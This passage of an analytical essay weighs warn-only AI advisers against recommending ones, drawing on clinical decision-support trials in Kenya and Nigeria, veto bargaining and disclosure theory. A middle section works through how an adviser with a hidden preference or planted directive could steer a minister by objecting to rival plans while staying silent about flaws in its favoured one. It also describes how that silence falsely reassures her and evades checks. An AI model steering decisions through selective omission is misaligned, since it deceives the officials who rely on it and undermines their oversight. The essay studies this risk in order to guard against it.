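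Even if sepsis alerts save lives, this does not support a warn-only rule, because they are situation alerts, triggered by a patient's condition rather than by something a doctor is about to do. A warn-only adviser could object if a doctor was about to send a patient with sepsis home, but it could not alert staff to one waiting in a corridor.

### From hospitals to other decisions

A minister may take warnings more seriously than doctors do because she would see fewer of them. The Alabama hospital's software gave an average of 11 allergy warnings for each patient who set off any. An adviser that checks only a minister's formal orders might object once a month, which would leave her staff time to read the objection. The hospital figures are probably a better guide to how people would respond to an adviser that reads every email and draft.

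Prescribing mistakes are also easier to identify than policy mistakes. Drug rules come from product information, clinical guidelines and experience with many similar patients. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, people who judged the same overrides usually agreed, with agreement scores between 0.79 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts reviewing a minister's decision to ignore a warning about a military deployment would probably agree much less often. A government would then find it harder to tell whether its adviser was good, and so whether officials should override it less.

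The hospital software in these studies mostly applied fixed rules, and many of its warnings were irrelevant because it overlooked facts in the patient's record. A language model could take more of the record into account, an approach tested in a trial in Kenyan clinics. Clinicians might then ignore it less often than the older systems, but greater accuracy would not remove the other obstacles Wilson describes. The kidney alerts did not help even though the diagnosis was almost always right.

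One of those obstacles may be smaller for a warning than for a situation alert, because not going ahead is always a clear response. But the need that prompted the action remains. A doctor who drops an antibiotic can often choose another from a familiar list, while a minister who withdraws an order may have no better plan ready.

In the warfarin trial, the hard stop blocked an action that some patients needed, even though the objection was well founded. The hospital learned this within six months because researchers followed the patients and a review board could end the trial. A ministry that counts only the orders its officials withdraw would miss delays to necessary actions, and might take high compliance as proof that the adviser works.

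## AI safety nets in primary care clinics

Most hospital alerts come from fixed rules, so they catch only the kinds of error those rules cover. AI Consult instead uses a language model to read a clinician's notes on the whole visit, and interrupts only when it finds a possible error. Penda Health uses it in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus an internship and often has no senior colleague to consult.

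The first version, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from that period. The model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, the clinician's first draft contained a risk that the final notes fully addressed. Clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits, and in January 2025 Penda introduced one that runs in the background.

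### When AI Consult interrupts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new version works. The clinician fills in the electronic record as usual. The software sends her notes so far to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, each time she leaves one of five parts of the record: the main complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, or the treatment. Penda's instructions to the model describe the clinic, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of good answers. Within about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

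| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing |

A red alert is a warning, not a hard stop, because the clinician can acknowledge it and change nothing. Clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick, which also shows that the tool is running.

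Penda also needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract. A minister would likewise find a warning unwelcome after announcing an order.

Penda set the thresholds with definitions and examples rather than probabilities. In one example, the model gives a red alert when a child has a cough and difficulty breathing but the notes don't include a breathing rate. In early tests, the model gave too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, but closing them all would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for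 children, which Penda does not routinely take. Staff adjusted the instructions until the alerts seemed worth the interruption, and nobody estimated the values of C and L in the threshold formula.

### Why it is not strictly warn-only

AI Consult recommends actions as well as warning against them. Sometimes the recommendation adds little because the warning already implies it. For example, when a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, a red alert warned that there was no sign of an infection the drug would treat, and recommended stopping it. Another clinician treated a man's cold with a tablet that combined a steroid and a sedating antihistamine. The alert warned against the tablet but also suggested a non-sedating antihistamine, which a warn-only rule would have forbidden. The clinician switched to one.

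Many alerts point out something the clinician has not done. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. A warn-only tool could have flagged a decision to send him home without an explanation for his heart rate, but Njeri would have had to decide for herself what to check.

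### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, most of whom work at Penda or OpenAI, analysed 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the work. The tool also ran for the other clinicians without showing them its output, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

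After a first month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those who didn't, 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. They also made 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits. The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although the same minutes also reduced other errors.

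The alerts achieved little at first. In the opening weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red output still unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. The reduction in treatment errors in the first month was only 4% and not statistically significant. Penda then asked respected colleagues to explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red output fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Coaching may not explain all of the later improvement, since Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable.

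A ministry could copy this approach, but comparing officials by how many warnings they leave unresolved rewards them for complying with false alarms too.

Clinicians with the tool also set off fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first output for at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% for the other clinicians. Korom and colleagues interpret this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag, much as the designers in Irandoust's survey learned to anticipate their critic. The notes did get longer, and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, found 22% fewer treatment errors when it rated them, compared with the 13% reduction found by physicians. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that model ratings may show a larger benefit because a model had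 already been checking the notes.

### What a green tick means

The physicians' ratings also show how much a clinician can infer when the tool does not flag a problem. The next table covers visits with and without visible alerts, sorted by the tool's final output for each part of the record.

| Share of visits with an error in | Final output red | Final output yellow | Final output green |
|---|---|---|---|
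| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

Diagnoses and treatments with a green tick were less likely to contain an error, but a third of those treatments still did. The colour did not help predict errors in tests. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since two physicians who rated the same notes agreed only modestly on which ones contained an error.

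The table cannot show whether the tick made clinicians less careful, because it combines those who saw the tick with those who did not. Errors fell overall among clinicians who had the tool, so any errors the tick caused were fewer than those the alerts prevented.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. In the group whose clinicians could not see the alerts, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination. In the other group, an infant died after red alerts recommended oxygen, but the clinician may never have seen them because red alerts did not appear reliably early in the study.

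### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A second study tested whether patients did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. They randomly assigned 52 of the officers to use AI Consult and followed patients for 14 days to check for treatment failure. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

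Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

The raw and adjusted figures probably differ in direction because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse. An invented example with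 two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the total is higher with it because most of the patients treated with it are at clinic A. Agweyu and colleagues do not give this explanation, but their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This supports the explanation less strongly than the count suggests, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The adjusted figure is still the better guide to the tool's effect because it compares patients within clinics.

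The trial was too small to settle the question. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

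In the same trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly safe and appropriate, about 92% in total. They rated 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They rejected it outright much less often than hospital doctors override drug warnings. But the panel judged their responses unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 232 responses were outright rejections, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases the clinician followed the advice fully or partly, and a count of overrides would miss them. In most of these, the clinician probably fixed one problem and left another.

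The alerts could be right so often partly because errors were common. In the 2025 study, the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits conducted without the tool. If half of the minister's orders were seriously flawed, 94% of her adviser's warnings would be right instead of 25%.

### Better notes without better care

The trial also found that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel was more likely to approve of their diagnoses and treatment plans. But the specific decisions the trial measured changed little. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. They did spend about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered the model's running cost of 4 cents.

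In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes reflect better care. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a plan for each. A language model then commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. A clinic physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The health workers' plans did not affect the patients' treatment.

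The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. The reduction of about one percentage point was not statistically significant. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary drugs but added more unhelpful tests. For instance, the model's feedback led to 27 extra tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive.

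Academic physicians who had not met the patients saw much more improvement than the treating physicians did. They reviewed the plans for 59 patients and found errors in a smaller share of the revised plans than of the originals, a difference of 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the treating physicians' ratings showed a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers had picked these 59 cases because the original plan looked harmful or the revision had changed the rating a lot, so the figures do not apply to all patients. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have understood its long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have had good reasons to doubt that more treatment would help.

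If the health worker overlooks a symptom, it won't be in the notes, so neither the model nor a human reviewer who reads only the notes can take it into account. To test how much this mattered, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's observations along with the health worker's plan. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

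The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. An adviser that warns readily needs users who can spot its false alarms. These health workers barely could, even though the researchers had told them to treat the advice as potentially flawed. The comparison assumes that the physician was right, and it relies on another language model, GPT-5, to classify the suggestions.

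Reducing errors may not change patients' outcomes within two weeks. AI Consult prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits in the 2025 study, but treatment failed for only about two patients per 100 in the trial. Most errors like these therefore could not have caused a treatment failure as defined in the trial. Many patients recover from a cold whether or not they take an unnecessary antibiotic, and untreated high blood pressure may cause harm only years later.

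Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expected a prescription may have been more satisfied when they got one. The share of patients not feeling better after eight days was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

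### The missing comparison

Neither study can show whether clinicians would do better if the model only warned them. The Kenyan trial compared AI Consult with no AI, and the Nigerian study compared plans before and after the model gave recommendations. Comparing the two studies would not help either, because the health workers, the instructions to the model and the measures of success all differed.

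Penda could run the missing test of a warn-only rule with few changes, because AI Consult already produces the reason for an alert separately from the recommended action. Half of the clinicians would see the alert's colour, the reason and the action, and the other half would see only the colour and the reason. Supporters of the rule would expect the second group to adopt fewer harmful suggestions, while critics would expect its clinicians to more often drop a bad treatment without finding a good one. Researchers would need to examine the patients as well as the notes to detect either effect.

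## How an adviser can steer decisions by staying silent

An AI adviser may favour one plan over others, unlike a drug-alert system, which has no preference about what the doctor prescribes. Its developer may have intended this, someone may have tampered with it, or its training may have gone wrong unnoticed. A warn-only rule stops such an adviser from naming its preferred plan, but the adviser can still object to all the others.

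### Steering down a list

The health minister has five ways to distribute the antiviral, A to E, all about equally good. She considers them in order and adopts the first one the adviser doesn't object to. Plan D uses a logistics company owned by the adviser's developer, so the adviser objects to A, B and C and stays silent about D. The minister adopts D, although nobody recommended it, and never considers E.

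If she heeds each warning with probability h, this works with probability h³, or 73% when h is 0.9 and 12.5% when h is 0.5. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, students dropped a safe drug after 64% of false warnings. At that rate, three false warnings in a row would all work 26% of the time. The odds also depend on where D comes in her list.

| Position of D | Warnings needed | Chance of D if she heeds 90% of warnings | Chance of D if she heeds 50% |
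|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Third | 2 | 81% | 25% |
| Fourth | 3 | 73% | 12.5% |
| Fifth | 4 | 66% | 6% |

If D is equally likely to come anywhere in the list, she adopts it 20% of the time without an adviser. A warn-only adviser raises this to 82% if she heeds nine warnings in ten, and to 39% if she heeds half of them. An adviser that could recommend D as soon as she raised another plan would raise it to 92% and 60% in the same two cases, assuming she follows recommendations as often as warnings. Banning recommendations therefore limits steering most when people are already sceptical of the adviser.

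These figures treat each of her decisions as independent. If half of all ministers heed every warning and the other half heed none, all three objections succeed 50% of the time instead of 12.5%. But a minister who has just dropped three plans in a row may start to doubt the adviser.

With only two options, one warning does the work of a recommendation, and the second option is often to do nothing.

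The adviser gains more from its objections when the plans differ widely in how much it likes them. Suppose each plan's value to the adviser is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Without objections, the minister takes the first plan, which is worth 1/2 on average. An adviser that can block k plans can make her stop at any of the first k + 1. If it knows in advance what she will propose, it picks the best of these, which is worth (k + 1)/(k + 2) on average. If it learns of each plan only when she proposes it, it does somewhat worse, because it must decide whether to block that plan before seeing the next.

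| Plans it can block | Average value if it foresees the list | Average value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

An adviser that recommended plans from the same list could do no better than the middle column. It would gain extra power by suggesting plans that nobody in the ministry would have thought of. This supports the claim that a warn-only rule protects people from outlandish plans, but the rule offers little protection when a harmful plan is ordinary enough that officials are likely to raise it themselves.

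### Steering without lying

An adviser can steer a decision toward plan D by pointing out real problems with plans A, B and C and saying nothing about an equally serious problem with D. Most plans have flaws, so it does not have to invent any. Anyone who checks its objections will find them accurate, so to detect the bias they would have to test whether it objects to similar flaws in different plans.

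Penalties for false statements may encourage an adviser to steer by silence. *Verification Required* (2026) describes a game in which one AI agent tries to persuade a second, which can check some of the first's claims. The designers penalise the first agent when a check contradicts it, and note that this makes blatant lies less attractive than omissions. A ministry creates the same incentive if it punishes its adviser for raising unfounded objections but not for failing to raise valid ones.

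An honest adviser also leaves many flaws unmentioned because they are too unlikely or too minor to justify a warning. If the threshold for warning is 2%, an adviser could warn against plan C and stay silent about plan D by putting the chance of a serious flaw at 3% for C and 1.5% for D, and few people could prove that the two estimates should be reversed. A few extra warnings would not stand out either. The adviser that checked 1,000 orders raised 49 false alarms by honest mistake, and steering the minister to D would add three more.

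Giving an adviser a hidden preference is easy. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes test instructions for an imaginary retirement adviser that praise one type of index fund, tell the adviser to compare other strategies with it, and forbid phrases such as "as instructed". Someone who wanted to sell these funds through a warn-only adviser could simply tell it never to object to them.

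An open recommendation at least invites the question of why the adviser chose it. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, work out how suspicious a sensible listener should be. In their example, a proposer picks one policy from a set that only he can see. A policy worth x to him is worth 2 − x to the person who must approve it, and x is 1 on average, so a policy picked at random tends to benefit both. But if he picks his own favourite out of K policies, the average value of x is

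1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

which is 1.83 for three policies and 2.08 for four. A listener who has no way to judge the proposal should therefore reject it if he had four or more policies to choose from.

Suspicion can also lead the listener to reject proposals that would benefit both sides. When the proposer has eight policies and there is a 25% chance that the listener can judge his proposal, he suggests something that benefits both of them 84% of the time, but only 34% of proposals pass. Both would do better if someone picked a policy at random.

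An adviser that uses selective silence is also cherry-picking, but only from the minister's own list, so it has fewer plans to choose from than an adviser that can recommend anything. However, the minister regards D as her own idea, which makes her less likely to ask why it was the only plan left.

### False reassurance

Selective silence also makes the favoured plan look safer than it is. Say that D has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and that an honest adviser would catch such a flaw 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the honest adviser is silent, the chance of a flaw falls to

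(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%

If the adviser would have stayed silent whatever it found, its silence gives the minister no information, so the chance is still 20%. But if she believes the adviser is honest, she will think the chance is 4.8%.

This can leave her worse off than if she had no adviser. If a second look takes eight hours and signing a flawed order wastes 100, she should check any order with more than an 8% chance of being flawed, so without an adviser she would check D. If she trusts a dishonest adviser, she signs D unchecked, which saves eight hours but wastes an average of 20.

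She does not have to be certain that the adviser is dishonest to protect herself. If she thinks there is a probability s that it would protect D whatever it found, the chance of a flaw after silence is

(0.04 + 0.16s) / (0.84 + 0.16s)

This passes 8% when s is about 18%. A minister with milder doubts would still sign.

### Why listeners do not see through silence

Economic theory suggests that withholding bad news should often fail. Suppose sellers' goods have quality scores from 1 to 10, which each seller can prove at no cost. If buyers assume that goods without a score are average, sellers with above-average scores will reveal theirs. Buyers then infer that the remaining goods are below average and offer less for them, so the better of the remaining sellers reveal their scores too. This continues until only sellers with the lowest score have nothing to gain by revealing it. Sanford Grossman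 and Paul Milgrom published versions of this "unravelling" result in 1981. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the result requires that disclosure is free and that everyone knows the seller has the information.

With a warn-only adviser, the chain never starts, because the rule does not let the adviser announce good news. In the market, buyers distrust silence because sellers with good products speak up. But a warn-only adviser that has checked a plan thoroughly and found nothing wrong has to stay silent, so it looks the same as one that is hiding a flaw. Penda's green tick would not solve this, since a dishonest adviser could show the tick too.

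Ronald Dye found a related exception in 1985. Investors may not know whether a company's managers have any news, and *The Kind of Silence* (2022) assumes that managers cannot credibly say they have none. Managers with bad news can then pass for managers with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a similar trick, in which someone with many poor investment returns pretends to have a shorter record.

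A small calculation shows how much room this leaves. A company's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and its managers know it with probability q. They reveal it only if it is higher than what investors would pay after hearing nothing. If investors reason correctly, that price is

100 × (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

When managers have a 50% chance of knowing the value, the price is 41, and they hide any value below that. When the chance is 90%, the price is 24, so even managers who almost always know the value can hide about the worst quarter of outcomes. The price approaches zero only as the chance approaches 100%.

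A minister is in a weaker position than these investors because advisers are so often silent about orders. In the example with plan D, even the honest adviser would be silent 84% of the time.

People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would react. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback, which a minister rarely gets.

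### Vetoes in politics

Political scientists have long studied people who can block proposals but not make them. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, explain the standard model, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal introduced in 1978. In this model, a legislature proposes a bill, and a president either signs it or keeps the current policy.

Suppose a programme currently costs $40 billion, the president wants to spend $50 billion and Congress wants to spend $80 billion. If Congress cannot override a veto, the president will sign any budget at least as close to $50 billion as the current one, which means up to $60 billion. Congress knows this and proposes $60 billion. The veto has kept the budget $20 billion below what Congress wanted, although the president never used it. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can learn nothing about how powerful the veto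 is from how often presidents use it.

Hawk-Eye and the design critic in Irandoust's survey both changed people's behaviour before any objection. Likewise, an adviser that rarely objects may still have a large influence on a ministry whose staff have learned what it will accept, so a government could not measure that influence by counting warnings.

Supporters of a warn-only rule can also cite the model. At $60 billion, the president is no better off than at $40 billion. Her veto protects her from a bill she would hate, but Congress takes all the gains from the deal because it makes the offer. According to Cameron and McCarty, this holds even if Congress can make new offers after a veto, as long as each side knows what the other wants.

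A veto can be more powerful when the proposer does not know what its holder wants. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that the holder may then reject proposals she prefers to the current policy to get an even better one. If both sides are patient, she may end up with nearly her ideal policy. But the proposer can sometimes prevent this by first making a modest offer that only someone who wants little change would accept. If she rejects it, he learns that she wants more change and can insist on his own favourite policy.

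A person with a veto can also influence a proposal by threatening to use it. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) summarises a model by Steven Matthews in which the person with the veto can send a message before the proposal is made. The message doesn't bind her or directly affect her payoff. If she threatens a veto, the proposer offers a compromise. If she signals that she will go along, he offers his own ideal policy. *Veto Bargaining* (Cameron, 2000) studies how US presidents have used both threats and vetoes when the other party controlled Congress.

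An adviser could use an early warning in the same way, by objecting to a rough draft to shape the final order. But a planner who knows that the adviser has its own preferences will treat its objections as bargaining moves. The minister who ended up with plan D did not bargain, because she thought the adviser was only pointing out flaws. A trusted adviser that can only warn can therefore have more power than a known opponent with a formal veto.

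### Several vetoes at once

By blocking a candidate for UN secretary-general in 1981, China determined what kind of person got the job, but not which person. A candidate needs nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council and no veto from any of its five permanent members. Kurt Waldheim sought a third term, and China, which wanted someone from the Third World, vetoed him in all 16 rounds of voting. The United States opposed China's preferred candidate, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. Both men withdrew, and the Council chose Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, a Peruvian diplomat who had stayed in Lima and not campaigned.

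The 2026 contest was similarly deadlocked. In October none of the seven candidates had the support of all five permanent members, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports leaked results from 30 November, a month before the current term ends. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 positive votes, two more than she needed, but two permanent members voted to discourage her.

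A ministry might use several warn-only advisers from different developers to stop any one of them from steering the decision. If one favours plan D and another favours plan B, each of the five plans will draw at least one objection. The minister would then have to judge the objections herself, which is arguably what supporters of the rule want. If the objections were binding, she might be unable to act.

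### Courts as negative legislators

Lawyers have debated whether a power to block can stay separate from a power to make policy. Hans Kelsen, the jurist who helped design Austria's constitutional court, argued that a court that annuls a statute acts as a "negative legislator", because it removes a law but does not write one. In *Legal science and constitutional judgments*, Duxbury (2022) tries to clear up misconceptions about this idea. In *Judicial Review of Legislation*, Kelsen argues that where officials can issue general rules, such as a minister's order, reviewing these rules is even more important than reviewing statutes, because officials are much more likely than legislatures to exceed their powers.

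The two roles have proved hard to keep separate. *Constitutional Courts as Positive Legislators in Comparative Law* (Brewer-Carías, 2010) starts from Kelsen's concept but covers courts that do more than annul laws. Even a court that only annuls laws usually explains why. If it strikes down three versions of a pension law because each excludes a different group, parliament knows a good deal about what the fourth version must contain.

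One defence of constitutional review is that judges enforce limits already in the constitution rather than impose their own preferences. The same defence can be made for an adviser that checks orders against written rules, as hospital software does. It is much weaker for an adviser that objects to whatever "looks like a mistake", because that standard comes from its training and nobody has voted on it.

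### How much a warning can convey

Information theory offers a rough way to compare how much an adviser can communicate under different rules. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An adviser that warns about 5% of orders, and gives no reasons, conveys an average of

−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

per order. An adviser that picks one of eight plans can convey up to 3 bits, about ten times as much. Over 1,000 orders, this comes to about 290 bits compared with 3,000.

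A narrow channel makes it harder for an adviser to pass on a complicated plan of its own. But officials can widen it by asking repeatedly. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of eight plans. The number of bits also doesn't measure the stakes, since one bit is enough to tell a general whether to launch an attack.

The adviser can convey even more information if it gives reasons for its warnings. If each warning comes with one of 1,000 possible reasons, it can carry about 10 more bits. Since the adviser warns about only one order in 20, the average rises by 0.5 bits per order, to about 0.79. If the adviser can write its reasons freely, there is no practical limit, because a paragraph of explanation can contain an entire plan.

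Even accurate objections to other plans can steer a minister towards one plan. The adviser might tell the minister that plan A needs refrigerated lorries the ministry does not own, that plan B needs 200 more drivers, and that plan C has no warehouse near the port. She now wants someone with refrigerated lorries, drivers and a warehouse near the port, and the logistics company in plan D has all three.

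Removing the reasons from the adviser's objections would make it harder for the adviser to steer decisions, but the decision-maker's staff could no longer tell a good objection from a bad one. A developer could compromise by restricting the adviser to a fixed list of reasons.

### Do current models withhold information on purpose?

Some evidence suggests that language models do not readily mislead people, even when they would gain from it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight models in a classic game of strategic advice. The model is given a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to a listener, who tries to guess it. The model scores highest if the guess is too high by a fixed amount, called the bias.

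In theory, a listener who knows about the bias should distrust precise claims, so the adviser can only be vague. With a bias of 0.12, the most the adviser could credibly tell the listener is whether the number is above or below 0.26. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser could credibly say which of seven ranges the number falls in.

The models typically stated the true number plus the bias, so a listener could work out the truth by subtracting a constant. Depending on the bias, their messages were between 1.8 and 4.5 times as informative as the theory predicts. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the models to maximise their own payoff.

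However, some of the models could play strategically when prompted. When a hint told them how many ranges the theory allows, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that these models have the ability but use it only when asked. This suggests that accidental steering is less of a worry, but a developer or intruder could still ask a model to steer. The models also had to send a message every time. Leaving out a warning doesn't require the skill of choosing the right range, so the game may understate how easily a model could mislead a minister.

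### Silence without intent

A model can also favour some plans unintentionally. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate the same output as more correct and less harmful when it is presented as their own. The inflated ratings were concentrated on incorrect code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Some ratings moved in the opposite direction, but five to ten times less often.

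An adviser limited to warnings can still steer decisions if the minister's staff ask it to draft an order and then ask it whether the order is sound. Suppose 20% of both human and AI drafts are flawed, and the adviser catches 80% of the flawed human drafts but only 60% of its own, with no false alarms. Then 4.8% of the human drafts that pass without a warning are flawed, compared with 9.1% of the AI's. The AI's drafts would also draw fewer objections, so staff might come to prefer them. The ministry would then in effect be following AI recommendations, which the adviser approves by not warning against them.

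The instructions an adviser receives can have a larger effect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* used 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem, such as air trapped in the chest. When asked to report all significant findings, the four models in the main test mentioned the life-threatening problem nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned that problem in only 8% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the four, did so in 53%.

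When the instructions said to report only the nodule, none of the four models ever mentioned the danger. They may simply have been obeying, but the request for a detailed work-up did not tell them to leave anything out. They usually did the assigned task well, so testing only that task would not have revealed the problem.

The study also tested three larger models on 24 of the cases. GPT-5 never mentioned the danger under either of the narrow instructions, although many of its responses were empty and only nine cases remained for the work-up comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, and in 96% even when the instructions explicitly forbade it to mention any other finding. Because the models differed so much, a government could not assume that a model it had not tested would mention the danger.

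*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes questions that test for a similar behaviour, in which a model answers a practical question but ignores a danger the user has already mentioned.

An adviser can make any of these omissions without having a hidden goal, but someone who controls its task can partly control what it omits. For example, an official who wants plan D to pass could tell the adviser to check orders only for legal errors, and the instruction would look innocent to anyone who read it.

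A second model with broader instructions can catch many of these omissions. In the radiology study, a small model wrote the reports for the 24 cases and never mentioned the danger. Another model, told to look for anything important that was missing, found the danger every time. On 24 similar cases without a hidden danger, it raised three false alerts but never invented an emergency. It disputed the follow-up for the nodule in one and flagged missing statements in the other two. At the same rate, a broad reviewer would raise about 120 false alarms over the minister's 980 sound orders, compared with 49 from the original adviser.

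## Executives, officials and military planners

An adviser that can object only when someone proposes to act favours whatever happens by default, even if it has no preferred plan. This makes decisions safer only if not acting is the safe choice.

| | Merger | Evacuation order | Air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody acts | The companies stay separate | Residents stay in the danger zone | The target survives |
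| Who bears the cost of delay | Shareholders, and staff worried about their jobs | Residents, especially those who need longest to leave | Soldiers or civilians whom the target threatens |
| Can anyone reverse the action? | Rarely, and at great expense | Mostly, since people can go home | No |
| Can anyone make up for a delay? | Often, unless another buyer steps in | Not once the roads have closed | Only if the target stays where it is |

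Stopping an action is safest when people could not reverse it but could make up for the delay. Mergers usually fit this description, and air strikes fit it in some cases but not others. An evacuation is often easier to reverse, but a delay may be impossible to make up for.

### Mergers and decisions to carry on

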